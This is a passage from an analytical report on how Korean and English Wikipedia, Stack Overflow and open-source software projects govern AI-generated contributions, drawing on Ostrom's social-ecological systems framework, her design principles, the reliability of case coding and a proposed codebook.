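Wikipedia's editors make many of their rules separately in each language, so they have made different collective choices about language models. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) summarise the responses of some of the larger editions in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. English Wikipedia's editors set narrow conditions for using the models, organised a clean-up project and created a procedure for quickly deleting unreviewed AI-written pages. German editors considered a complete ban. The paper also cites earlier research on why agreement is slow. As Wikipedia grew, reaching consensus among everyone became harder, and smaller groups organised around particular topics increasingly interpreted the policies for themselves.

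Korean Wikipedia adopted AI first and set limits later. In April 2025 one of its editors released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate articles from English and draft new ones. Only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but their AI-assisted work accounted for 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27.0 per cent of added content. Other editors couldn't review the articles as quickly as they arrived. The community organised extra reviewing and eventually limited the tool's use.

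Adjusting the rules was easier than in most software projects because Wikipedia's software tags every edit made with WikiVault. Editors could see how much the tool produced and check what happened to those edits without relying on contributors to disclose its use. Most users were also experienced editors who know the community's norms and stay in the community. Song and colleagues interviewed ten of the 55 users, so they heard mainly from people who chose the tool, and one member of the research team belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported the tool's development. The case shows that a community can learn from using a tool and then set limits on it, but it would be risky to expect the same from a project whose contributors are mostly strangers.

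### Whether rule-making is too slow

The best evidence on speed across many projects comes from Hora and colleagues, who examined 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy in the 10,000 most popular repositories that met their criteria. Maintainers created eight of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026. By the time of the study, which appeared in the second half of 2026, they had already revised 51 per cent of the 92 at least once. Creating and modifying the files took 196 commits (recorded changes). If each file took one commit to create, the other 104 were revisions, or about two for each file that changed.

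Some revisions tightened quality controls, clarified disclosure or extended a policy to new activities such as AI-generated reviews. Others made the policy easier to find. Frequent revision shows that maintainers can change these texts within months, but not that the changes worked, and it may mean that the first version was hasty. The 92 files come from less than 1 per cent of the repositories searched, though other projects keep their AI rules in more general documents.

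Whether months are fast enough depends on how quickly the load grows. As an illustration, suppose the work reaching reviewers doubles every $D$ months and a new rule removes a share $s$ of it. The load returns to its old level after

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

months. If the community needs $L$ months to agree on each rule, it keeps up only when $T \geq L$. A rule that halves the load buys one doubling time. Reports to curl roughly doubled in a year, so halving them every six months would be more than enough. The slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues counted rose from 62 to 342 a month between January and May 2026, which means they doubled about every 1.6 months. At that rate, a community that takes six months over each rule, as LLVM did, would have to remove about 92 per cent of the load each time.

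The rapid doubling probably overstates the danger, because maintainers may also have become quicker to label things as slop, and such growth cannot last. The formula also assumes that the community can keep finding rules that work. Curl's experience suggests that this may be the harder condition to meet. Its maintainers could end the payments themselves, but by April they had found no equally simple remedy for accurate reports.

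The cases better support the view that communities adapt within months once someone has authority to decide. LLVM and SymPy both went from a first draft or discussion to an adopted policy in that time. But these are well-known projects with active developers, and Manita and Amari point out that smaller projects may have neither a lively mailing list nor an institution like LLVM's council. The communities also changed only rules they control, and none could slow the supply of AI-written work from outside.

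### How law can give communities authority

The central idea of *The State-reinforced self-governance framework* (DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah, 2025) is that a government can use its powers to help such communities govern themselves instead of writing all the rules for them. A government can authorise them to make decisions, require them to cooperate, pay for the work, or remove legal restrictions. It can also use the same powers to prevent people from organising.

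The idea takes its name from a 2013 study of Japan, where national, regional and local governments enabled farmers to run their own irrigation systems. DeCaro and others then applied it to six river basins in the United States. Where people had failed to adapt, the law had given them too little authority, responsibility or operational resources. This is an association in six cases, so it can't show that changing the law would have been enough. But it suggests checking for each of the three separately, since authority is of little use to people who lack the resources to exercise it.

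Applied to software, the framework suggests that projects usually have enough authority over their own rules. curl needed no one's permission to end its payments, and Baltes and colleagues note that software development has no central authority that could override a project's decision. Projects have less authority over their hosting company and anonymous operators, and many don't have enough reviewer time. A law could require large hosting sites to let projects cap incoming contributions, make operators traceable, or fund the checking of security reports. These ideas apply the framework, but DeCaro and colleagues did not propose them. A badly designed law could make things worse. For example, requiring volunteers to answer every vulnerability report within a week would add responsibility without adding resources.

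### Handing enforcement to AI

Maintainers who are short of time may want AI to enforce their rules as well, but some enforcement doesn't need AI. SymPy already has a bot that checks whether a pull request includes release notes, and in *PR descriptions being deleted* Benjamin suggests having a bot close requests that don't follow the template. Meurer guessed that nearly all the missing sections came from people who had opened the request without using GitHub's web page, usually through an AI agent. But opening a request without the web page is legitimate, so a bot would also close requests from some people who had done nothing wrong.

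A SciPy maintainer similarly suggested a bot to close pull requests with no AI disclosure, and remarked on the irony. Such a bot can check whether a disclosure exists but not whether it is true. A SymPy developer described a contributor who declared that a person had written all the code and tests. The developer thought the tests were obviously AI-generated and that the declaration looked AI-written too. When the developer raised this, the contributor deleted their account.

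Using a language model to judge whether a contribution is worth reviewing would go much further. LLVM's policy leaves that judgement to maintainers because the factors involved are "impossible to weigh objectively", and it bans automated review tools that publish comments without human review. The approved bot fits this policy because people decide on the changes it proposes. Cost may be another obstacle. haru-44 (2025) tried GitHub Copilot's automated review on a SymPy pull request and found it convenient but of uncertain value. The review also used a paid allowance that not every contributor has.

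Even an accurate filter can treat many people unfairly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pull requests are slop, and an AI filter closes 90 per cent of the slop and 5 per cent of everything else. It closes 270 bad requests and 35 good ones, so about one closure in nine is a mistake. Maintainers would save a lot of time only if they didn't recheck all 305 closures. Letting contributors appeal would limit the rechecking to disputed cases, though an agent can write an appeal as easily as it wrote the pull request.

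Delegated enforcement can also move rule-making to another level without anyone deciding that it should. If a project's policy is to have an AI model close "low-value" contributions, the model's interpretation of "low-value" becomes the rule that contributors actually face. When the provider updates the model, that rule may change overnight, with no proposal, discussion or vote. A project could reduce this risk by running each new version of the model on a fixed set of past pull requests that maintainers decided themselves, and requiring people to approve any large change in the results as a change of policy.

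## Diagnosing knowledge resources with social-ecological variables

Korean Wikipedia's editors agreed to limit their AI tool, while other communities argue for months or never act. In *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, Ostrom (2009) uses the SES framework to study when the users of a resource will organise to protect it. She argues that they probably will if most of them, and their leaders, expect the benefits of managing the resource to outweigh the drawbacks, which include the time it takes to agree on rules, the short-term gains people give up by following them, and the risk that others will cheat.

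Measuring what people expect to gain or lose is difficult and expensive, so Ostrom looks for conditions that researchers can observe. The SES framework arranges these in tiers. The second tier, below the four main groups (resource system, resource units, governance system and users), lists 33 variables in no order of importance. Each can have more specific variables below it. For example, McGinnis and Ostrom (2011) suggest in *SES Framework* that "size" could mean a geographic area or the number of species living there. Ostrom identifies ten second-tier variables that field studies have frequently linked to whether users organise.

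### Choosing the resource

An analyst has to decide what the resource is before scoring its size or mobility. *A diagnostic procedure for applying the social-ecological systems framework in diverse cases* (Hinkel, Cox and colleagues, 2015) offers ten questions for this purpose. The first four cover what the researcher wants to explain, who benefits, which shared goods provide those benefits, and whether using any of them leaves less for others. The answer to the fourth depends on the activity. Commercial fishing removes fish from a lake, anglers put many of theirs back, and people who only watch the fish remove none.

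The same applies to an encyclopedia or a question-and-answer site. Reading or copying a text leaves it intact, but submitting one for others to check uses up some of their limited time. Copying can also use up server capacity. Song and colleagues mention that programs that collect Wikipedia's text in bulk strain its servers.

The analysis below therefore treats contributors' and reviewers' hours as the resource units, much as in the software project. The resource system is the community that supplies these hours, together with whatever recruits, trains and keeps its members. The text is a public good that these hours produce and maintain. This classification is a choice, and other choices can lead to different diagnoses.

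Unused reviewing time can't be saved for later, but new hours become available each day no matter how many were used the day before. In this respect, reviewing time resembles an angling spot, which Hinkel and colleagues describe as fully available again once the angler leaves. The reviewers themselves are more like a fish stock, because a community may need years to replace an experienced editor who quits. A busy week may therefore do no lasting damage, but a busy year could if it leads reviewers to quit.

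### The ten variables

The middle column below paraphrases Ostrom. The right-hand column applies her variables to epistemic commons and is not part of her article.

| Variable | Expected effect on self-organisation, and the reason | In an epistemic commons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the resource system | Moderate size is best. Very large territories cost too much to mark, monitor and understand, and very small ones yield too little | How many subjects and contributors the community covers |
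| Productivity of the system | A middling level is best. People see no need to act if the resource seems abundant or is already exhausted | How much reviewing the community can do, compared with what arrives |
| Predictability of the system | Positive. People need to estimate what a rule would achieve | Whether people can foresee how much work will arrive and how a rule would change it |
| Mobility of the units | Negative. Wildlife costs more to observe and manage than trees | How easily volunteers can take their time elsewhere |
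| Number of users | Usually negative, because large groups find it harder to meet and agree | How many people send work that others must check |
| Leadership | Positive. Respected people who have organised something before can do so again | Trusted editors or moderators who can draft a rule and get others to discuss it |
| Norms and social capital | Positive. People who trust each other spend less on reaching agreements and checking compliance | Whether contributors keep agreements and expect others to |
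| Shared knowledge of the system | Positive. Organising seems less costly to people who understand how their actions affect each other | Whether contributors can see the backlog and what they add to it |
| Importance of the resource | Positive. Otherwise organising may not be worth the effort | How much contributors would lose if the site declined |
| Freedom to make collective-choice rules | Positive. Autonomy makes it cheaper to agree on rules and keep out invaders | Whether the community can change its rules and software without a company's permission |

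Productivity has a non-linear effect on whether people organise to manage a resource. Ostrom argues that people have to observe some scarcity before they invest in organising. By extension, a site with plenty of idle reviewers has no reason to restrict AI, while a site whose reviewers have mostly left may have nobody to write the restriction. As AI adds to reviewers' workload, it could first make collective action more likely and then less likely. A community that waits for clear proof of overload may therefore miss the period when it is best able to respond.

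Having more users can sometimes help a group manage a resource. Monitoring extensive community forests in India takes so much labour that larger groups can do it better. A clean-up of AI-written articles could also benefit from having more users. Readers don't count as users here, because reading doesn't take up reviewers' time.

Hinkel and colleagues advise interpreting each variable by the role it plays in explaining outcomes. Mobility matters because it is difficult to know where moving units are and who is responsible for them. People trying to protect reviewers' time face this difficulty when a volunteer can leave without notice. Copies of an article don't cause it, even though text would rank highest in mobility if the term were taken literally, because people can copy it anywhere instantly.

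Unpredictability can also change the scale at which people organise. Ostrom cites herders who responded to unpredictable local conditions by organising across a larger area, where good and bad conditions partly balance out. Similarly, if each software project's load varies a lot but the total is steadier, projects might gain from rules that cover a whole hosting site. Such rules would not help if a new AI model increased every project's load at once.

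The effect of each variable depends on the others, so an analyst can't simply add up the favourable scores. A respected leader may achieve little if the company that runs a site makes all the rules.

### Stack Overflow: fewer questions, and harder ones

Stack Overflow is a public site, founded in 2008, where programmers ask and answer questions. Activity fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, collect the main estimates. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with other websites and found a 25 per cent fall. Xue and colleagues made comparisons within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14 per cent, reaching 27.9 per cent over time. An earlier version of their study had put the fall at 2.6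 per cent.

The 25 per cent estimate covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), so it is a poor guide to activity on the site now. The largest falls were in posts about the most widely used programming languages. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) cites a similar finding that activity fell most in communities whose questions the model could answer. One would expect both patterns if programmers were asking AI instead.

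In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine what kinds of questions people stopped asking. Their data cover more than two million questions, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. To measure difficulty, they sampled 30 questions a day, 54,600 in all, and had an AI system label each as basic, intermediate or advanced. The main analysis covers the programming language Python.

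The share of basic questions fell from an average of about 33 per cent before the release to about 7 per cent three years after it, and the share of intermediate ones fell from 53 to 35 per cent. Advanced questions rose from 15 to about 54 per cent. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the result without relying on the AI labels. Similar changes appeared across 30 programming languages and were largest in the most common ones.

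These figures are shares, so they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions than before. If $x$ is the fall in the total number of questions, the number of advanced questions changes by a factor of

$$\frac{53.8}{15}(1-x)$$

This is greater than 1 only if the total fell by less than about 72 per cent. If it fell by more, even advanced questions would have declined in number, though they make up most of those that remain.

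Han and colleagues also conclude that the decline in easy questions is concentrated almost entirely in topics on which AI models had plenty of training data. They compared questions with the most common topic tags to questions with the rarest. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points for common tags and 0.11 points for rare ones. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Rare tags account for very few questions, so their figures vary more by chance. The evidence for a decline in easy questions is therefore much better than the evidence that the decline depends on training data.

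### How much of the decline AI explains

A comparison with other websites can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of anything else that changed only at Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki demonstrate a related problem on Reddit. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities where AI is a less plausible substitute. They used data from December 2021 to May 2022 and from the same months a year later to avoid seasonal differences.

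Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts don't seem to have hidden a larger fall in human-written ones. The researchers estimate that the share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. They often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different types of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. In six communities devoted to casual curiosity, for instance, posts fell by 18.3 per cent relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT appeared. But these communities had already been shrinking by about 18 per cent a year, so the fall is weak evidence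 that people were turning to AI.

This doesn't show that Stack Overflow's decline had the same cause. Han and colleagues repeated their topic analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, so the change in what people ask is unlikely to be just an older trend continuing. The drop in the total number of questions could still have several causes. For example, after 15 years the archive may have already answered most common questions, so fewer people needed to ask them.

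Reddit's developer communities are perhaps the most informative comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Burtch, Lee and Chen that found no decline there, although AI can answer programming questions that people would otherwise have posted on Reddit or Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people also visit such communities for recognition and shared experience, which AI can't easily replace. If so, Stack Overflow was more exposed because its users came mainly for answers. But the study compared each community with itself a year earlier, so an existing trend could also have affected the result.

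### A commons that people stop using

Most of the software projects in earlier sections had too many contributions. People who ask AI privately instead of posting on Stack Overflow take less of the answerers' time, but they also add nothing to the public record. Hinkel and colleagues distinguish the problem of restraining use of a shared good from that of getting people to maintain it. In the Swiss Alps, villages long limited how many cows each farmer could graze on shared meadows. Now that there are fewer farmers and many earn their living from tourism, the bigger problem is getting enough cows onto the meadows to keep bushes and trees from taking over. Some villages have begun to allow cows from elsewhere.

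Unlike an overgrazed pasture, Stack Overflow may need more use. The site banned AI-generated content shortly after ChatGPT's release, and Han and colleagues describe enforcement as imperfect. Even perfect enforcement would only control what people post, and couldn't make someone post a question that an AI system had already answered.

Losing easy questions is not necessarily harmful. A thousandth question about a common error adds little to the archive, and answerers may be glad not to receive it. The loss matters more for new tools, which the archive barely covers. It may also make it harder to recruit answerers if people learn to answer by starting with easy questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns* warns that a continuing decline, especially among junior developers, could leave an increasingly expert and unrepresentative population.

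### Korean Wikipedia: more articles than editors could check

WikiVault, the translation tool that put Korean Wikipedia's reviewers under pressure, was a response to a shortage of volunteers. One editor told Song and colleagues that Korean Wikipedia had about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5 per cent as many active contributors.

The developers foresaw some of the risks, so they displayed a notice with instructions to review each translation, and required editors to switch the tool on in their settings to keep it from spreading too fast. They didn't announce the project while building it, because they expected a tiring argument about AI before anyone had tried the tool. Korean Wikipedia doesn't require prior approval for such tools, so they could release it first and remove it if people disliked the results.

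WikiVault's 55 users created 7,607 articles with it during the study, about 138 each, and nearly all were translations. Some editors compared each translation with the English original before publishing, but one usually published straight away and planned to check the text later. Another counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations, a larger backlog than editors had expected.

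Song and colleagues used matched comparisons to follow the articles over time. For new articles, they formed 4,360 pairs, each with one article created with WikiVault and one created without it in the same week and on the same broad subject. In the week of creation, the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed. A week later the difference was 2.0 points. The WikiVault articles were 68 per cent longer than the others at first and still 65 per cent longer after 12 weeks.

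For existing articles, the researchers formed 1,767 pairs and compared changes before and after the first WikiVault edit. In the following week, the WikiVault articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely to receive another edit by a person. This difference had largely disappeared by the fourth week.

The tool therefore seems to have led to a short burst of extra editing on each article, while most of the added text survived. The study doesn't measure accuracy, so the text may have survived because it is good or because nobody has had time to examine it. Some of the early edits may be the translator's own corrections.

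As the backlog grew, editors created a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and formed a team to work through it. This wasn't enough. One editor who valued the tool feared that others would demand a complete ban on AI, and proposed a daily limit for each user and a way for administrators to restrict people who abused the tool. After a public discussion, the community introduced the daily limit on 23 February 2026. The study's data end on the same day, so they show that the community organised but not whether the limit reduced the backlog.

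The tool could also affect the supply of future reviewers. Almost 80 per cent of its users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it, and they drew on that experience when they checked translations. Song and colleagues worry that if most people start with WikiVault, fewer will gain this kind of experience. But one newcomer said that without the tool he might have given up while learning Wikipedia's technical conventions.

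### Whether the variables separate the two cases

McGinnis and Ostrom describe how Basurto and Ostrom scored three Mexican fishing communities low, medium or high on each variable. Those scores helped explain why two communities organised and the third did not. The scores below follow the same method but are this report's own judgements. "Unclear" means the studies discussed above provide no good basis for a score.

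| Variable | Stack Overflow | Korean Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | High: one of the largest sites of its kind | Medium: about a tenth of English Wikipedia's articles |
| Productivity | Unclear: fewer questions arrive, but answerers may have left too | Medium: reviewing continued but fell behind |
| Predictability | Low: new models keep changing which questions people need to ask | Medium: editors expected a backlog but underestimated it |
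| Mobility | High: people can easily ask or answer elsewhere | Medium: volunteers can leave, but many have stayed for years |
| Number of users | High | Low for the tool (55 editors), higher for the whole site |
| Leadership | Unclear | High: experienced editors built the tool and proposed the limit |
| Norms and social capital | Unclear | High: most of the tool's users were established editors |
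| Shared knowledge | Unclear | High: tags and a public category showed the backlog |
| Importance | Falling for people whose questions AI can answer | High for long-standing editors |
| Freedom to make rules | Medium: a company runs the site | High: editors agreed on the limit themselves |

On every variable scored for both cases, Korean Wikipedia's score is more favourable to self-organisation. This is weaker support for the framework than it seems, because anyone who scores the cases today knows how they turned out, and with ten variables one can almost always find some explanation for a difference between two cases.

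Stack Overflow also organised, at least enough to ban AI-generated content. The ten variables concern whether users will create rules, and Ostrom warns that those rules may not be enough in the long run. The two cases may therefore differ less in the ability to make a rule than in whether any rule could address the cause of the problem.

English Wikipedia is much larger than the Korean edition and has far more contributors. Under the framework, both differences should make organising harder, yet English Wikipedia's editors adopted rules on AI and organised a clean-up. A larger group may well make this easier because it has more people to do the cleaning. But if group size can explain both success and failure in organising, the framework needs a further condition to predict which will occur.

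Korean Wikipedia's success also has an explanation outside Ostrom's ten variables. Its editors controlled the tool, so they could build a daily limit into the software. The same 55 people couldn't have done this if they had pasted in translations from an ordinary chatbot. Ostrom's longer list includes two variables that are not among the ten, the technology people use and the processes for monitoring and sanctions. For AI delegation, these may matter more than some of the ten.

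A better test would compare communities facing the same problem, including some that tried and failed to agree on a rule. Researchers would score the communities before learning the outcomes. It is also unclear whether different coders would give the same scores.

### Why undefined concepts matter more for digital resources

In *Enhancing the Ostrom Social-Ecological System Framework Through Formalization* (2014), Hinkel, Bots and Schlüter argue that the framework's concepts need formal definitions. Without them, two researchers can use the same word for different things and believe they are comparing the same thing. In their example of cows grazing on a meadow, one researcher could treat the grass as the resource unit and the cow as the technology that harvests it, while another could treat the cow as the unit. Hinkel and colleagues consider neither choice clearly better.

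For the two knowledge commons, this choice can reverse the diagnosis:

| Resource unit | Stack Overflow after ChatGPT | Korean Wikipedia after WikiVault |
|---|---|---|
| Public texts | Fewer new questions, so productivity fell | Much more new text, so productivity rose |
| Volunteers' hours | Fewer demands on answerers, so scarcity probably eased | More articles to check, so scarcity increased |

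A researcher who measures "productivity" by counting texts would conclude that Stack Overflow was in trouble and Korean Wikipedia was thriving, while one who counts working hours could conclude nearly the opposite. If a database combined their scores, no statistical method could detect the contradiction. Fishery researchers also disagree about definitions, but they are less likely to confuse the amount of fish with the hours spent fishing.

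"Size" is also ambiguous. For Stack Overflow, it could mean the archive, the number of people answering or the number of programming languages covered. AI could cause the number of people answering to fall quickly while the archive kept growing slowly, so a researcher would have to specify which one the score describes.

The ten questions of Hinkel and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by making the researcher state the activity and the stock it uses. Some ambiguity remains because the framework has no good way to represent activities that depend on each other. On Korean Wikipedia, translating an article uses the translator's time and creates work for a reviewer, who then has less time to write about Korean subjects. Hinkel and colleagues suggest that for such cases it might be better to replace the resource system and units with a description of each activity and what it takes from the others.

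Formal definitions also can't settle what a community wants to protect. English Wikipedia's articles reflect its editors' views about what is important and how to describe it, and WikiVault brings in those views along with the facts. Some Korean editors feared that their edition would become a mirror of the English one. If they regard a distinct Korean perspective as the shared resource, even accurate and fully reviewed translations could weaken it. Song and colleagues find that editors have so far kept producing articles with no English counterpart at a fairly stable rate, but caution that the balance might change if many more editors used the tool.

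## Coding and comparing many cases

Comparing two communities can't show which of ten variables caused the difference between them. In the 1980s Ostrom had plenty of case studies, but their authors had recorded different things. If a study of a fishing village didn't mention guards, a reader couldn't tell whether the village had none or the author hadn't asked. Her team therefore began coding the studies, which means asking the same questions about each one and recording the answers in fixed categories.

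### Four databases

Ostrom, Agrawal and colleagues (1989) wrote the manual for coding and comparing cases. It covers studies of how people succeeded or failed in managing inshore fisheries, small and medium-sized irrigation systems, communal forests and grazing lands. According to the SES Library's *Resources*, the resulting common-pool resource (CPR) database underlies *Governing the Commons*.

Researchers later adapted its questions for a database of irrigation systems in Nepal and for the International Forestry Resources and Institutions (IFRI) programme. SESMAD, a database for comparing large social-ecological systems, started from the SES framework instead. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016) describes the difficulties of combining such data. The counts below, from the paper's supplement, give each database's size at that time.

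| Database | A case | Variables | Outcomes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | A resource and its users, as described in a study | About 600, on the resource, its users, their organisations and their rules | State of the resource and equipment, trust, rule-following, equity | 87 |
| Nepal irrigation | An irrigation system | Over 600, adapted from CPR | Probably similar, such as the upkeep of canals | 274 |
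| IFRI | A forest and its users | Over 600, adapted from CPR | Probably similar, such as the state of the forest | 233 |
| SESMAD | A whole social-ecological system | 125 | None fixed; each theory specifies its own | 9 public |

IFRI's researchers talk to forest users, so they can ask about something they missed. Someone coding published studies usually can't.

In SESMAD, researchers divide each case into interactions, the unit of analysis. An interaction about governance links exactly one shared resource or pollutant with at least one group of actors and one set of institutions. The manual recommends recording many small interactions instead of a few complicated ones. Researchers can also enter a theory and record which cases support or contradict it.

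### The eight design principles

Ostrom's team wanted to know which rules kept resources productive, but the long-lasting systems had no specific rules in common. In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight more general design principles that these systems seemed to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles on 77 cases. It split three of them in two, making eleven conditions. The table shows how many successful and failed cases met each condition, counting only cases with enough information.

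| Design principle | Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | 1A. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| | 1B. The limits of the resource are clear | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules that fit | 2A. Rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| | 2B. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
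| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitoring | 4A. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| | 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
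| 7. Right to organise | Outside authorities don't challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Several layers of organisation share the work of governing | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among successes than failures. The association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all except nested enterprises, which reached only the 10 per cent level. Most failures also met the last two principles, so these do little to separate the two groups. Accountable monitors and proportional benefits separate them best, but the evidence on each includes ten or fewer failures. The paper's effect sizes for the two halves of principle 2 don't follow from these counts, so it is safer to rely on the counts.

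Cox and colleagues also rated how far 91 studies supported the principles, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence. Studies that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, slightly more supportive than those that did, which suggests that the support isn't just a result of researchers finding the principles because they were looking for them.

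In such data, an apparent effect can still be the cause. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community-managed forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forest was already in trouble. Similarly, a survey of software projects might find that those with strict AI policies have the longest review queues, even if the policies work.

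### Combinations of principles

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, asked which combinations of the eleven conditions are associated with success. They recoded 69 of the 77 cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. The 39 successes met an average of 8.7 conditions, and the 30 failures met an average of 4.3. The researchers write that every case with ten or eleven conditions succeeded, but their table gives success rates for these cases of 86 per cent in irrigation and 83 per cent in forestry. The claim may apply only to the cases with complete data.

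The study compared combinations of conditions using qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a set of present and absent conditions and uses Boolean algebra to find the simplest sets that go with an outcome. The method needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. In most of the successful combinations, clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and conflict resolution were necessary, along with five or six other conditions. That is nearly the whole list, so the result is not much more specific than a finding that successful cases meet almost all the conditions.

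Eleven conditions, each present or absent, allow $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations, of which 27 cases can cover at most 27. Baggio and colleagues checked their results by repeating the analysis twice, first treating all missing conditions as absent and then as present. The combinations changed enough that they warn against drawing general recipes from them. They seem right in their more modest conclusion that the conditions work together and that both halves of principle 2 are common in successes and rare in failures.

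They also suggest that accountable monitors matter less in fisheries than in irrigation or forestry. This is doubtful because information on accountability was missing for 13 of the 20 fisheries.

### Why two teams can code the same cases differently

Cox and colleagues could assess proportional benefits in 22 cases. Baggio and colleagues coded the same condition in 51, although they used fewer cases from the same collection. Part of the difference arises because the 22 include only cases with a clear outcome, but at most 14 of the 77 cases can have lacked one. Baggio and colleagues were probably more willing to infer from indirect descriptions whether the condition was present.

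Ratajczyk and colleagues, who worked on the same recoding, give an example from a fishing village in Kenya. Three coders had to rate the quality of the fish at the end of the period. One gave a 4, another gave a 3, and the third recorded that the text didn't have enough information. The study mentioned that fish stocks had declined, which concerns the number of fish and not their quality. After discussion, the team coded the answer as missing.

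Such discussions can produce agreement for the wrong reason. Ratajczyk and colleagues warn that coders who argued more forcefully or kept better notes may have had an advantage. They also found signs of coder drift, in which coders gradually change how they apply a question. Several coders seem to have considered more than the agreed outcomes when judging overall success.

The two teams also defined success differently. Cox and colleagues defined it as successful long-term environmental management, while Baggio and colleagues required the resource to be free from deterioration and its users to be free from conflict and distrust. A fishery with healthy stocks and bitter disputes could therefore count as a success for Cox and colleagues but not for Baggio and colleagues. Neither team could judge durability well, because most studies described a single short period.

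The cases are a selected group, because researchers choose which communities to study and publish on, and coders then drop studies with too little detail. Ratajczyk and colleagues took their cases from Cox and colleagues and couldn't fully reconstruct how the set came about, because Cox and colleagues hadn't published explicit criteria for dividing longer studies into cases.

Many other projects share these difficulties. Cumming, Epstein and colleagues (2020) find in *Advancing understanding of natural resource governance* that researchers using the SES framework choose and define variables ad hoc, so their studies overlap little. Yes-or-no measures also group unlike cases together. For example, a village acting alone and one with strong support from outside partners may both be coded as having "local autonomy". Cumming and colleagues want clearer definitions, better evidence on causes and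 more data over time, rather than more variables.

### Why 90 per cent agreement may mean little

Coders sometimes agree by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two coders read 100 policies and record whether each one limits the number of contributions. Each coder answers "yes" five times and "no" 95 times, but they never answer "yes" for the same policy. They agree on 90 per cent of the policies. Chance alone would give $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is about −0.05, and the results give no evidence that the coders can agree on which policies set a limit. If they had instead agreed on 45 "yes" answers and 45 "no" answers, and split the ten disagreements evenly, agreement would still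 be 90 per cent but kappa would be 0.8.

Something similar happened in the recoding of the commons cases. One team of three agreed on success or failure 66.7 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for any number of coders, was −0.063. The team would get these figures if it judged six cases, agreed fully on four, had one dissenter on each of the other two, and gave the same verdict in 16 of its 18 individual judgements. Such a team may be competent, but its cases vary too little to show whether it can tell success from failure. A reliability test therefore needs enough cases of both kinds.

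Agreement also varied by question, and was highest for boundaries and lowest for nested enterprises, which coders had to infer from scattered descriptions. Many scores were above 0.65, a threshold slightly below the usual minimum of 0.70. Ratajczyk and colleagues recommend testing agreement on a sample before coding everything, revising the questions until agreement is acceptable, and checking it again during coding.

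### A proposed codebook for AI delegation

The following codebook is a new, untested proposal. Its unit of analysis is an interaction like those in SESMAD, made up of one scarce resource, the people whose AI-assisted work draws on it, and the community that can make rules about it. A software project's pull requests and its vulnerability reports would therefore be separate cases.

Coders would record the rules in force on 1 March 2026, then compare outcomes from March to August with the same months of 2025. Fixed dates would let them include communities without visible trouble, which have no crisis to start counting from.

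The outcomes would be the median wait for a person's first response, the number of reviewers active in both years, and the number of newcomers whose work was accepted. People who hadn't seen the rules would take these figures from activity records, because a coder who had seen a strict rule might assume that the project was coping. The three figures should stay separate because one outcome can improve while another gets worse, as Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) point out in *The Commons*.

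The table applies the ten other variables to two cases from earlier sections.

| Variable | curl's vulnerability reports | Translation on Korean Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scarce resource | Time of people who check reports | Time of editors who check articles |
| 2. Incoming work per reviewer | Reports doubled; number of reviewers missing | 7,607 articles from the tool; number of reviewers missing |
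| 3. Most autonomous use of AI | Unknown | AI-generated text that a person publishes |
| 4. Who may submit | Anyone | Editors who switch the tool on |
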